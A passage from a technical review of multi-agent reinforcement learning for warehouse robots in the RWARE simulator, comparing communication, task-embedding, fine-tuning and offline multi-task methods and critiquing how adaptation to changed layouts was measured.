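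The robot first passes each observation through a fixed random layer that turns it into 64 numbers. Both the prediction and the subtraction use these numbers rather than the raw observations.

Each part of the message has its own training signal. The prediction network learns by making its errors smaller:

L_pred = ‖f(oₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁) − oₜ‖

The encoder has a partner network, the decoder, that tries to rebuild xₜ from the five numbers. Both learn by making the rebuilt version closer to the original:

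L_enc = ‖Dec(Enc(xₜ)) − xₜ‖

This second signal stops at the encoder, so it cannot make the prediction network produce errors that are easy to compress. Neither signal depends on rewards, so the five numbers reflect everything the robot failed to predict, including things that don't affect deliveries.

The five bits make up for this, since the robot learns them from the rewards. The A2C algorithm treats each bit as one more action and changes the policy's parameters θ along

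Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ, m_R,ₜ | oₜ; θ) · (Rₜ − V(oₜ; φ))

Rₜ is the total discounted reward from step t onwards, and V is the critic's estimate of it. Training adjusts the critic's parameters φ to reduce (Rₜ − V(oₜ; φ))².

Suppose a robot on the Shelf-Shift floor drives up an aisle where it passed a shelf on its left thousands of times in training. The robot has its coordinates, so its network predicts a shelf there, but the cell is empty. The difference between the prediction and the observation goes into the five numbers that its partner receives one step later.

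The partner must then use the messages, but its training did little to prepare it for this. Shelves never moved between episodes during those 10 million steps. The surprises that went into the messages came from obstacles, the other robot and requested shelves coming into view, so the robots had no chance to learn a signal meaning "the shelves have moved". About ten fine-tuning updates leave very little time to learn one.

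Ordinary surprises may also hide the useful ones. In *Novelty-Gated Experience Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kota, Fan and colleagues point out that agents can still be surprised in familiar places because their teammates keep changing their behaviour. They studied a different signal, the error in an agent's value estimates, but the same problem applies here. A robot cannot fully predict where its partner will appear, and each move forward reveals cells that may hold a requested shelf.

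### The results

Lee and colleagues compared UES+R with four other methods: IA2C without messages, MAPPO with its centralised critic, and two methods that sent only the reward-trained bits or only the unexpectedness numbers, each still in a ten-part message. The table gives the average and standard deviation of delivered shelves per episode over five seeds. The "kept" columns, which are not in the paper, divide each score by the same method's training score.

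| Method | Training | Goal-Shift | Kept | Shelf-Shift | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C, no messages | 2.16 ± 0.12 | 2.04 ± 0.13 | 94% | 1.34 ± 0.04 | 62% |
| Reward-trained bits only | 2.12 ± 0.30 | 2.04 ± 0.14 | 96% | 1.33 ± 0.12 | 63% |
| Unexpectedness only | 2.21 ± 0.20 | 2.04 ± 0.25 | 92% | 1.25 ± 0.09 | 57% |
| UES+R | 2.51 ± 0.07 | 2.29 ± 0.07 | 91% | 1.45 ± 0.07 | 58% |
| MAPPO | 2.54 ± 0.49 | 2.45 ± 0.50 | 96% | 1.31 ± 0.22 | 52% |

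Judged by deliveries alone, UES+R matched MAPPO in training, although each of its robots learned separately, and it had the highest score on Shelf-Shift. Its Shelf-Shift lead over IA2C is 0.11 shelves, about three times the standard error (the uncertainty from having only five seeds), so it is probably not due to chance. Its lead over MAPPO is less certain because MAPPO's results varied so much between seeds.

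However, UES+R's lead over IA2C shrank when the warehouse changed, from 0.35 shelves in training to 0.25 on Goal-Shift and 0.11 on Shelf-Shift. On Shelf-Shift, UES+R lost 42% of its training score, while IA2C lost 38%. If the messages had helped the robots adapt, the lead should have held steady or grown.

The four-point difference in losses is only about twice its standard error, so it is not firm evidence that UES+R adapts worse. Measuring adaptation as a share of the old score also favors weak teams, as Abu and colleagues acknowledge, because a team that does nothing before and after the change keeps all of its score. IA2C started with a lower score than UES+R, and may have earned most of it from nearby shelves that were still easy to reach after the move.

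### Why every method scored lower on Goal-Shift

All five methods scored 0.08 to 0.22 shelves lower with extra goal cells than without them. This is odd, because a pair that ignored the new cells should have done about as well as before.

Much of the drop may come from how Lee and colleagues measured the scores. The training column gives each method's highest performance during training. The other columns are cumulative averages over the fine-tuning period, including the first batches, before the robots had learned anything new. Comparing a peak with an average produces a drop even if nothing has changed. If a pair's average stayed at 2.04 shelves and its test scores varied around that with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected best of 100 independent tests would be about 2.17, close to IA2C's training score of 2.16. The 0.05 and the 100 are invented, but they are modest, and they produce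 a drop as big as IA2C's on Goal-Shift.

The cumulative average also hides any adaptation. A pair that improved steadily from 1 shelf to 2 during fine-tuning would score 1.5, the same as a pair that delivered 1.5 throughout. Lee and colleagues call these scores "post-adaptation performances", but a post-adaptation score would use only the final batch. They also report no score from before fine-tuning, so the table cannot show how fast any method learned.

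Even allowing for the peak, the robots clearly did not gain from the new goal cells. One likely reason is that their observations, as in standard RWARE, do not include goal cells, so a robot would discover a new one only by happening to carry a requested shelf across it.

This is a particular problem for the unexpectedness messages, which contain only differences between predicted and actual observations. A new goal cell causes no such difference until a robot first delivers a shelf there by accident. The shelf then drops off the request list, which the carrier can notice. With about 100 episodes of fine-tuning, there was little time for this to happen often enough to matter. Goal-Shift therefore tests whether robots find new delivery points by chance, which the method was not designed to help with.

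### Can the robots reach the shelves by the wall?

The losses on Shelf-Shift, between 0.79 and 1.23 shelves, are too large to be explained by how the scores were recorded. Either the robots failed to adapt or the new layout allows fewer deliveries. Lee and colleagues report that neighbouring shelves block the ones at the wall, making them very hard to fetch.

In RWARE's standard layout, shelf blocks are two cells wide, so every shelf touches an aisle and a robot can carry any of them out directly. If a standard block, two cells by eight, is moved against a side wall with a free path at each end, the eight shelves along the wall no longer touch the aisle. Robots can still carry out the two at the ends by the end paths, but the other six are blocked in. An empty robot can drive under the shelves on the aisle side and lift one of the six, but it cannot carry it back out.

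One robot cannot solve this alone. It could carry the blocking shelf into the aisle, but it could then put the shelf down only in an empty storage cell, and the only empty cell is the one it has just cleared. The two robots could do it together if one carries the blocking shelf into the aisle and waits out of the way while the other drives under the wall shelf, lifts it and leaves through the gap. The first robot has to keep the gap open until the second has returned the wall shelf to its original cell.

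The rewards discourage this. The helper would earn 0.125 for the delivery and 0.125 for the return, but in the same time it could earn 1 by delivering and returning an accessible shelf itself. The pair would also make one delivery instead of two. It is therefore sensible for robots to leave sealed shelves alone as long as they can reach another requested shelf, which leaves fewer useful shelves to search for. If six of every sixteen shelves were sealed, an average of 1.5 of the four requests would be for shelves not worth fetching.

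Longer trips would also reduce the number of deliveries, especially in such short episodes. A robot that starts beside a requested shelf five cells from the goal cell can deliver it at step 12 and, if its next shelf is equally near, deliver that one at step 34. If both shelves are ten cells away, the second delivery comes at step 49. At eleven cells, it would come at step 52, after the episode has ended, so the extra cell halves that robot's score.

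Short episodes also hide how sealed shelves would affect a working warehouse. A shelf leaves the request list only when a robot delivers it. If robots avoid sealed shelves, requests for them build up on the list as new requests replace completed ones. With six in sixteen shelves sealed, these requests would fill all four places on the list after roughly seven to ten deliveries, and work would stop. In the experiment, a new episode starts with a fresh list after fewer than two deliveries, but in a real warehouse the unfilled requests would remain.

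### The missing reference score

Lee and colleagues report no score for pairs trained directly in Shelf-Shift, so their results can't show how much of UES+R's drop came from a harder floor and how much from a failure to adapt. UES+R fell from 2.51 to 1.45, a loss of 1.06 shelves. If pairs trained on the new floor reached only 1.6, the harder floor would account for 0.91 of that loss and failure to adapt for 0.15, and UES+R would have done very well. If they reached 2.3, the floor would account for only 0.21 and failure to adapt for 0.85.

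The researchers behind confusion-based communication recognised this problem. In the journal version of their work, *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (first posted in 2021, published in 2025), Shraga, Azran and colleagues divide a group's score U in an environment M by the highest score that any set of policies could reach there:

Û(M) = U(M) / U_max(M)

A group is resilient relative to the optimum if Û stays high after the change. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the researchers use a simpler measure in their experiments, the share of the old score. They argue that this is enough to compare groups that go through the same change. That is reasonable for ranking methods, but it doesn't show whether even the best one adapted well.

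In a small warehouse, getting an approximate answer takes little computing time. At the speed measured for the 2021 benchmark, simulating 10 million steps takes a little over two hours on one processor core. Training all five methods directly in both altered warehouses, with five seeds each, would take 50 runs and about 110 hours of simulation, plus the time spent on learning. Researchers can do the runs in parallel.

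Such runs would be most informative on Shelf-Shift. A pair trained on Goal-Shift could ignore the new delivery points and still match its old score, so that score is a rough minimum. Any real loss there must therefore come from the robots rather than the layout.

### Other explanations for the lead

Lee and colleagues attribute UES+R's lead to the combination of the two messages, because neither half did better than IA2C on its own. The half-messages look like a fair test, since all three kinds have the same length. But UES+R also trained with a larger weight on A2C's entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices over several actions so that it keeps exploring. Lee and colleagues set this weight to 0.05 for UES+R and 0.01 for IA2C and both half-messages.

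More exploration could plausibly raise the scores by itself, because rewards are so rare in RWARE. A policy that keeps some randomness may also cope better with an unfamiliar layout, since its robots are less likely to keep driving at the same blocked cell. Lee and colleagues may have chosen the best setting for each method separately, which would make the comparison fair in practice, but it would still be unclear whether the messages or the extra exploration produced the lead. Running IA2C with a weight of 0.05 would help settle this.

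Lee and colleagues also report no test of the messages themselves, such as scrambling them or switching them off after training to see whether the score falls. They leave the meaning of their messages to future work. Abu and colleagues ran a similar test in an apple-picking game, where one group of agents broadcast randomly chosen observations. After the largest changes, this group kept about 26% of its score, compared with 33% for agents that sent confusing observations. After medium changes, the random group kept 43% and the other group 45%. This suggests that choosing confusing observations helps a little, at least in that game.

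MAPPO was meant to be an upper limit for the other methods. Lee and colleagues suggested, based on its low score on Shelf-Shift, that shared training data does not prevent overfitting to the training warehouse. That may be true, but MAPPO was never a strict upper limit, because its critic helps only during training. Afterwards each MAPPO robot acts on the nine cells it observes, while a UES+R robot also receives information from its partner. This extra information could let a team beat MAPPO. MAPPO also kept 96% of its score on Goal-Shift and had the highest score there, so its weakness is specific to the moved shelves.

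### One layout for each change, and two robots

The five seeds show how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary between warehouses, because Lee and colleagues tested only one arrangement with added goal cells and one with shelves nearer the walls. If the shelves were moved one cell less, all of them might remain accessible, and the five methods could rank differently. The abstract of a later version describes experiments on "multi-agent cooperative tasks" in general, so the team appears to have tested beyond the warehouse, but the abstract gives no scores.

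A setup with two robots is also a weak test of communication, since they seldom get in each other's way. Messages about the surroundings may matter more on a crowded floor, where a robot could warn others away from a closed aisle before they join the queue.

Larger teams would have to send and process more messages, though, because every robot sends its message to every other robot and each policy takes all the messages it receives as input. In a team of two, each robot receives ten numbers per step. In a team of 100, each would receive 990, most of them about parts of the building it will not visit soon. Lee and colleagues say that sending every message to everyone is unworkable for large teams, and suggest that robots learn which messages to attend to.

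## Adapting a trained team to a new warehouse layout

Lee and colleagues gave their pairs only about 5,000 steps of practice on Shelf-Shift and trained no reference team there. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023, first posted in 2022), Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues trained teams in one kind of warehouse and let them continue learning in another for 25 or 50 million steps. For comparison, they also trained new teams from scratch in each second warehouse. Their method, multi-agent task embeddings (MATE), should help robots recognise the kind of warehouse they are in, but it made less difference than the choice of warehouses. In three of the six transfers, further training of an old team did no better than starting again, and in one of those it failed almost completely.

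### Shelves on one side or both

Suppose two robots work in a wide warehouse with shelves on the left and the right. If each takes one side, they rarely meet and don't waste steps driving towards the same shelf.

If all the shelves stand on the left, a robot that learned to keep to the right has nothing to do. Both robots must work among the same shelves, perhaps in different aisles, and get past each other while one is loaded, so dividing the warehouse by side no longer works. A strict split is imperfect even with shelves on both sides, because two requests drawn at random land on the same side about half the time, leaving one robot idle.

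A robot that sees only a small area around it can't tell at the start of an episode which kind of warehouse it is in. It has to drive around, remember what it saw, and then choose a strategy.

### An encoder that identifies the warehouse

MATE adds two neural networks to an ordinary learning algorithm. The encoder turns a robot's experience so far into a short list of numbers, the task embedding, which the policy and critic receive as extra input. The decoder is there only to train the encoder. At each step:

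1. The encoder reads the history τ₁:ₜ and outputs three averages μ and three spreads σ. Together they describe a bell-shaped distribution q over possible embeddings.
2. The training program draws an embedding z, which has three numbers, from that distribution.
3. The decoder receives z, the current observation oₜ and the action aₜ, and predicts the next observation and the reward.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions more accurate.

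This works because the layout affects what a robot will see next. In the warehouse experiments, each step forward brings a new row of five cells into view, which the decoder can't predict from the current view alone. If z encodes that this building has shelves only on the left, the decoder should predict open floor when a robot drives into the right half.

With ô and r̂ for the decoder's predictions, the loss is

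L(φ, ψ) = E[ ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖² + (r̂ₜ − rₜ)² ] + β · KL( q(z | τ₁:ₜ; φ) ‖ N(0, 1) )

Here φ and ψ are the parameters of the encoder and decoder, and E is the average over embeddings drawn from q. The first two terms are the squared errors in the predicted observation and reward. The last is a penalty for moving the embedding away from a standard bell curve with average 0 and spread 1:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

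Schäfer and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the encoder moves one of the three averages from 0 to 2, KL rises by 2, which adds 0.2 to the loss. The move therefore lowers the total loss only if it cuts the prediction errors by more than 0.2. This penalty makes the encoder less likely to record details that don't help prediction.

The reward term probably contributes little in a warehouse, where nearly every reward is zero and the delivery rule never changes. The encoder must therefore be learning mostly by predicting observations.

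### Independent, centralised and mixed versions

In the independent version, Ind-MATE, each robot has its own encoder and uses only its own experience. A robot that has crossed only open floor has little information about the layout, even if its partner has already found the shelves.

The centralised version, Cen-MATE, solves the problem by using one encoder that reads all the robots' observations, but the robots then need a constant link to one another or to a central computer while they work. This makes it unsuitable for strictly decentralised control, though it may still be usable in a real warehouse, since a central program already directed the Kiva robots.

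Mix-MATE is a compromise. Each robot has its own encoder, but during training the decoder works from a weighted mixture of the robots' embeddings:

q(z) = Σ wᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ | τᵢ)

A small network sets the weights wᵢ from all the observations. The decoder is not needed after training, so each robot can use its own encoder alone. In one episode with shelves on the left, the first robot received most of the weight after it reached the shelves, and the second robot's share increased once it could see them too.

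### The warehouses and the training

Schäfer and colleagues changed the RWARE observations to make transfer easier. Each robot sees a five-by-five square, compared with the three-by-three square that Papoudakis and colleagues used. For each of the 25 cells, the robot observes whether there is a shelf, a requested shelf, another robot, a goal cell or a wall. It also observes its own direction and two facts about its position and load, for a total of 131 numbers.

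The list leaves out the robot's coordinates, and the view turns with the robot, so policies can't tie a habit directly to a particular cell as they can in standard RWARE. Robots can also see a goal cell when they come close. Both changes should help a team in a new building, so its results may be better than those of standard RWARE robots.

Each layout name covers a small group of warehouses of different sizes, with shelf blocks 3 to 10 cells long. The aim was to adapt a team trained on one group to another group, which differs from training on many varied warehouses to prepare for unseen ones.

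The teams learned with MAA2C, the actor-critic method with a centralised critic. Each robot earned a reward of 1 for each delivery it made, and the scores are the robots' total rewards over 500 steps. In the second warehouse, the researchers froze the encoders and continued training the policies and critics. They compared MATE with "fine-tune" teams, which went through both training phases without embeddings, and "scratch" teams, which trained only in the second warehouse. All the policies had a memory, so even these baselines could learn to recognise a warehouse.

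### The results

The second phase lasted as long as the first, 25 million steps for the first four rows and 50 million for the last two. The scores are interquartile means with standard deviations over five seeds. An interquartile mean leaves out the extremes, so with five runs it is roughly the average of the middle three.

| Transfer | Fine-tune | Scratch | Mix-MATE | Cen-MATE | Ind-MATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
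| Tiny to Small, 2 robots | 8.54 ± 2.29 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 7.96 ± 4.11 | 10.90 ± 2.97 | 5.97 ± 3.41 |
| Tiny to corridor, 2 robots | 22.26 ± 5.58 | 23.00 ± 2.91 | 25.39 ± 10.17 | 28.59 ± 7.10 | 26.98 ± 4.06 |
| Tiny to Small, 4 robots | 28.48 ± 0.92 | 0.12 ± 0.87 | 27.69 ± 1.21 | 26.58 ± 1.32 | 26.61 ± 1.14 |
| Tiny to corridor, 4 robots | 42.75 ± 3.70 | 50.13 ± 1.84 | 43.96 ± 3.30 | 45.53 ± 2.42 | 43.12 ± 2.31 |
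| Both sides to one side, 2 robots | 0.03 ± 3.49 | 12.39 ± 6.75 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 3.08 ± 4.50 | 0.02 ± 0.00 |
| One side to both sides, 2 robots | 7.06 ± 3.95 | 0.04 ± 0.62 | 7.34 ± 3.39 | 3.45 ± 3.11 | 5.26 ± 3.69 |

Teams trained from scratch delivered almost nothing on Small, with either two or four robots, or in the warehouse with shelves on both sides. Fine-tuned teams did far better in all three cases. In the one-sided warehouse and the simpler corridor warehouses, teams trained from scratch learned the task, and fine-tuned teams at best matched them.

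Earlier training probably helped mainly because the robots already knew how to fetch and deliver a shelf. That knowledge helps much less when a new team can find the rewards by itself.

### When earlier training does harm

*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2025)* defines negative transfer as outside knowledge delaying or hindering learning, compared with learning from scratch. The four-robot corridor is a clear example, since fine-tuned teams delivered about 15% fewer shelves there than teams trained from scratch, a difference of about four standard errors. The centralised version of MATE recovered some of the loss but still delivered almost five fewer shelves than the teams trained from scratch.

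Fine-tuning went much worse for the move from both sides to one side. Teams trained from scratch reached about 12.4, while fine-tuned teams reached about 0.03. The fine-tuned teams' standard deviation of 3.49 suggests that one run learned something, since four runs near zero and one near 8 would produce similar figures. Fine-tuning is still a poor choice for an operator who trains only once.

Scratch teams in the both-sided warehouse scored 0.04 after 50 million steps (last row of the table), and their training was the same as the first phase of the fine-tuned teams' training. The fine-tuned teams had therefore presumably learned almost nothing before the move, and had no good division of labour to unlearn. This makes it doubtful that the robots had learned to take a side each and couldn't unlearn it. To test that explanation, researchers would need a team that was already competent with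 shelves on both sides.

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that trained policies explore less than new ones, whose actions are close to random. This makes sense for the corridor, where the robots had already learned settled behaviour in Tiny. It fits the one-sided case less well, because a team that gets hardly any rewards has little to learn settled behaviour from, and its training includes a bonus for unpredictable actions.

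Another possibility is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning. Robot-arm experiments show similar effects. In *Reset & Distill (2024)*, simulated arms were much worse at learning to push an object around a wall if they had trained on another task first, and the kind of plasticity loss studied earlier didn't fully explain this. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement (2026)* compared a critic pretrained on 64 tasks with a new one. The pretrained critic began with a clear lead, lost it after one round of training and then fell behind. MATE's fine-tuning also kept the old critic, which may have been part of the problem. Resetting the critic and keeping the policy would be an easy way to test this.

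### What the embeddings added

Cen-MATE beat plain fine-tuning in four of the six warehouse transfers, Mix-MATE in three and Ind-MATE in two. Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs. On Small with four robots, plain fine-tuning beat all three versions. The researchers also chose MATE's settings with a small search on the wide-warehouse transfers, which should have favoured it. On the one-sided floor, it still lost badly to teams trained from scratch.

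The embeddings seemed to distinguish the warehouses. Schäfer and colleagues trained Cen-MATE only in one-sided warehouses, then plotted its embeddings in three layouts. The unseen both-sided warehouse formed a separate cluster, while the left-sided and right-sided warehouses were close together but still distinct. Yet in the move from one-sided to both-sided warehouses, Cen-MATE scored 3.45 and plain fine-tuning scored 7.06, so an embedding can identify the warehouse without helping the policy choose better actions there.

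MATE did better in Boulder-Push, a game in which agents must push a box together. When the researchers enlarged the grid from 8 × 8 to 12 × 12, teams trained from scratch scored 0.69, fine-tuned teams 1.24 and Mix-MATE 2.32. One agent can't move the box alone, so every agent has to react correctly to the new task. Warehouse robots can deliver shelves independently, so they have less to gain from better teamwork.

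The extra networks added between 10% and 23% to the running time in the Tiny tests.

### How much practice counts as adaptation?

Schäfer and colleagues describe the problem as adapting with limited fine-tuning, but they allowed fine-tuning to last as long as the original training. At the speed they measured for two robots without MATE, 25 million steps take about ten hours on a personal computer. If one step represents one second of driving, the same practice would take about 289 days of continuous driving in a real warehouse. That much practice is realistic only in a simulated copy of the warehouse.

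With this much practice, the experiment measures whether an old team is a better starting point than a new one for a full training run. Shelf-Shift allows about one five-thousandth as much practice, so it measures something closer to what the robots can do when they first enter a new layout. A team could do well on one test and badly on the other. In the four-robot corridor, for example, the old teams may have led for the first few million steps and then fallen behind.

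In their review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) recommend that every study state whether it allows no adaptation, some fine-tuning or full retraining. They describe task embeddings, including MATE, as a way to adapt "with minimal retraining", which may be a fair description of the idea, although 25 million steps is not minimal.

The comparison also depends on which training steps are counted. On Small, the fine-tuned team had 50 million steps in total, while the team trained from scratch had 25 million. If the old team already exists, its earlier training requires no new computation. If a company is starting with no robots, it would be fairer to give the team trained from scratch all 50 million steps. That could matter a lot on Small. In the 2021 benchmark, with four robots, MAA2C reached 10.30 from scratch after 40 million steps, and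 MAPPO reached 27.00, close to the fine-tuned teams' 28.48. The observations and block sizes differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that more steps or a stronger algorithm could remove much of the fine-tuned teams' advantage.

### Reading the scores without a scratch team

The fine-tuned scores are misleading without the scratch column. The corridor with four robots has the highest fine-tuned score, 42.75, but teams trained from scratch did better there. Small with two robots has a mediocre fine-tuned score of 8.54, but new teams there delivered almost nothing. Judged by its fine-tuned score of 0.03 alone, the one-sided warehouse would look impossibly hard.

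Some researchers build the comparison into the score. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts (2024)* tests an agent that collects items on a grid, and measures its gain over a simple greedy rule as a fraction of the gain made by an agent trained under the new conditions:

score = (J(π_old, new) − J(greedy, new)) / (J(π_new, new) − J(greedy, new))

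The paper treats the agent trained under the new conditions as an upper bound. That assumption would fail badly in RWARE, where the fine-tuned score on Small with two robots is more than 400 times the score of a team trained from scratch. Scores from scratch can show whether earlier training helped, but not how many deliveries a warehouse allows. A hand-written rule or a route planner with a full map would give a steadier reference, since neither depends on finding the first reward by luck.

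### Later methods

Later studies measure a team's learning speed separately from its final performance. In *ASALT*, Akula, Perepu and colleagues (2026) transferred teams between battles in the video game StarCraft II and recorded both the steps needed to reach 80% of the final reward and the final win rate. In three transfers to battles with more enemies, plain fine-tuning reached the 80% mark 6% to 22% sooner than training from scratch, but its final win rate was three to five percentage points lower.

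ASALT keeps the old networks frozen and trains a new network beside them. Small adapter networks translate the new observations into a form the old networks can use, and the new network draws on their internal signals. Unlike MATE, ASALT doesn't require both tasks to have the same number of agents and the same size of observation. In a transfer between battles that need different tactics, ASALT reached the 80% mark after 2.9 million steps and won 89% of its battles. Teams trained from scratch also won 89% but took 8.9 million steps, while another transfer method took 11.8 million and won 71%. ASALT may avoid the other method's poor results because its new network can explore freely and ignore old knowledge that doesn't help. Its savings in computing time are proportionally smaller than its savings in steps. Moving from three soldiers to eight took 27 hours with ASALT and 49 from scratch.

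*MATES (2026)*, which is unrelated to MATE, goes further in preserving old skills. It freezes a policy trained on the task with a single agent, then trains only small adapters on the policy's inputs to account for other agents. The adapters have 3.5% to 7.3% as many parameters as the full network, and the results are competitive with full fine-tuning. This could let a warehouse robot learn to fetch shelves on an empty floor before it learns to handle traffic.

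Other researchers avoid retraining by giving the policy a map. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields (2026)*, the program computes a table of distances to the goals for each new building and reuses the policy unchanged. On larger warehouse and sorting layouts outside its training set, throughput stayed within 1.3% of WPPL, a search-based planner. The problem is simpler than RWARE in one respect, because the robots already know their destinations.

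Adaptation can also happen while the robots are working. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations (2026)* compares fixed settings, tuned for 300 robots on one map, with a controller that keeps adjusting them. The fixed settings lost throughput when the number of robots changed, and lost more when the size of the shelf blocks changed. Because the controller adapts during the scored run, any throughput it loses while searching for better settings lowers its score. By contrast, MATE's final scores don't include the deliveries its robots missed during their 25 million steps of practice.

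## Training on many warehouses and testing on unseen ones

A team trained in many different warehouses might not need retraining when it moves to a new one. Researchers at InstaDeep, the company behind the Jumanji version of the warehouse, tested this in September 2026. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues trained single models on recordings from up to eight RWARE tasks, then ran them on twelve other tasks with no further training. On average, models trained on several tasks scored 5.4 times as high as models trained on one. However, all twelve test tasks have more robots than any training task, and seven of them use a warehouse from the training set. The gain is therefore better evidence about crowding than about altered layouts.

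### Learning from recordings

In offline learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded runs without acting in the warehouse. This could suit an operator whose robots already produce logs, because letting half-trained robots experiment in a working warehouse would be expensive.

Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025), in *Oryx*, describe two main difficulties with teams learning from recordings. The algorithm may overrate an action that never appears in the recordings, and it can't discover the mistake because it can't try the action. Larger teams make this worse because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. The robots may also learn habits that don't fit together. If one recorded team kept left in the aisles and another kept right, a robot copying the first could keep getting in the way of a robot copying the second.

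Hidaoui and colleagues compared three ways to train the same network. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, good and bad alike. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learns action values, but with a penalty that pushes down the values of actions missing from the recordings. The third method, Oryx, copies recorded actions selectively. For a recorded action a after history τ, it minimises

−(1/Z) · exp(A(τ, a) / α) · log π(a | τ)

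A is the advantage, or how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average, and Z is a scaling factor. The temperature α controls how selective the copying is. At the study's setting of 0.1, an action with an advantage 0.2 higher than another's counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much. Training uses only actions that the recorded robots took, but gives the good ones far more weight.

All three methods make the robots choose in turn, so the second robot's choice depends on the first's, the third's on the first two, and so on:

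π(a | τ) = π(a₁ | τ) · π(a₂ | τ, a₁) · π(a₃ | τ, a₁, a₂) · …

Formanek and colleagues tested Oryx in a small maze where two agents had to pick different colours at the start, remember their choice, and get past each other to the matching goals. Oryx succeeded 99% of the time when it learned from mixed recordings and 94% when it learned only from successful ones. A version of Oryx in which the agents didn't choose in turn never succeeded.

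The robots need a central controller or a fast link to share observations and choices at every step, which Hidaoui and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. Sharing this information makes their task much easier than that of an RWARE robot, which acts alone on what it observes in the nine cells around it.

### One model for different team sizes

Hidaoui and colleagues let one network control teams of different sizes by filling the places of missing robots with zeros and leaving those places out of the training loss. They also shuffle the order of the robots at every update, so the network can't learn behavior that depends on a robot's place in the list. Without the masking and shuffling, held-out scores on RWARE fell by about 16%.

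The model receives no label for the warehouse, so it has to infer the type of warehouse from the observations, the number of robots and the results of their actions.

Each update uses 480 sequences of 20 steps, divided evenly among the training tasks, so with eight tasks each contributes 60. Filling each batch from one randomly chosen task instead lowered held-out scores by 37%, the largest effect of any design choice the researchers tested. They did not compare even sampling with sampling in proportion to the amount of data, which would show whether longer recordings crowd out shorter ones.

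They also made the network predict probabilities for 51 ranges of value between −20 and 20, rather than a single number. Returns vary a lot between warehouses, and large errors in a busy one could otherwise disrupt learning in a quiet one. The change improved Oryx's held-out scores by about 8% and made little difference to CQL.

Cherepanov, Bulichev and colleagues extend the idea of one shared model to different simulators. They train MARL-GPT offline on StarCraft battles, simulated football and POGEMA, a grid simulator for path finding. This tests whether one model can master several kinds of task, not whether it can handle a warehouse it has never seen.

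### How the researchers made the recordings

The recordings came from Sable, a system that learns by acting in the simulator. *Sable* (2024), by Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, describes a network that remembers earlier steps and lets robots choose their actions in turn. Sable's normalised RWARE score was 0.81, compared with 0.51 for MAPPO. Without the memory, it did only about as well as an older method that also lets agents choose in turn.

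Hidaoui and colleagues trained Sable separately on each task and saved test episodes at regular intervals. The smallest dataset has 15,616 episodes per task, taken from 122 points in training, so it includes both unskilled early teams and skilled later ones. The last column below, which is not in the paper, shows the average number of recorded steps per episode.

| Training task | Recorded steps (millions) | Average episode length |
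|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 7.5 | 480 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 6.5 | 416 |
| Tiny, 8 robots | 4.7 | 301 |
| Small, 2 robots | 7.5 | 481 |
| Small, 4 robots | 6.6 | 423 |
| Medium, 2 robots | 7.3 | 469 |
| Medium, 8 robots | 2.5 | 160 |
| Extra large, 8 robots | 5.8 | 372 |

Episodes are shorter with more robots because InstaDeep's simulator ends them at the first collision or invalid action. On Medium, episodes with eight robots lasted about a third as long as those with two. Much of what a large team has to learn in this version of RWARE is how to avoid collisions.

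### What a normalised score means

Hidaoui and colleagues divide a model's return on each task by the return that Sable reached when it trained on that task:

score = J(π_many, new) / J(π_Sable, new)

A score of 1 means that a model with no experience of the task did as well as the system trained on it. The denominator is a reference score, which Lee and colleagues' Shelf-Shift results lacked.

The scores are only as reliable as the reference, though. If Sable did badly on a crowded floor, a model could score well there with very few deliveries. Mahjoub and colleagues note that RWARE has no straightforward way to keep the difficulty right as the number of robots increases.

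Equal scores can also represent different numbers of shelves. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) reports absolute returns in the Jumanji warehouse for three methods. Four robots delivered 25 to 29 shelves per episode on Tiny and 11 to 19 on Small, depending on the method. Relative to those returns, a score of 0.62 would mean about 16 to 18 shelves on Tiny but 7 to 12 on Small.

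For the final scores, Hidaoui and colleagues tested the best-performing checkpoint from each run on 320 new episodes, which keeps one lucky test from inflating the score. If they chose the checkpoint by its results on the test tasks, however, the scores would still be slightly too high, because an operator facing an unknown warehouse couldn't choose that way.

### More tasks, more data and larger models

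These are the average scores on the twelve held-out RWARE tasks after training on all eight tasks, with standard errors:

| Method | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| CQL | 0.620 ± 0.066 |
| Oryx | 0.587 ± 0.054 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.415 ± 0.050 |

CQL and Oryx are too close to rank, but both did better than behaviour cloning by more than two standard errors. Hidaoui and colleagues contrast this with earlier single-agent research, in which simple copying usually won. They think the results differ because the earlier work used only recordings of expert runs, whereas their own recordings include many poor runs, and a method that can tell good actions from bad has more to gain from a mixture.

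The 5.4-fold gain is an average over the three methods. The three scores in the table average 0.54, so the single-task models must have scored only about 0.1, or roughly a tenth of what Sable achieved. RWARE had the largest gain of the four simulators in the study but also the lowest final scores. In the other three, the best method scored between 0.80 and 0.89.

As Hidaoui and colleagues added training tasks one at a time, scores on held-out tasks rose almost steadily and then levelled off, while scores on the training tasks gradually fell. They suggest that the network was too small to master all eight tasks. Fine-tuning in a second warehouse sometimes caused negative transfer, but here the extra tasks still helped in unfamiliar warehouses.

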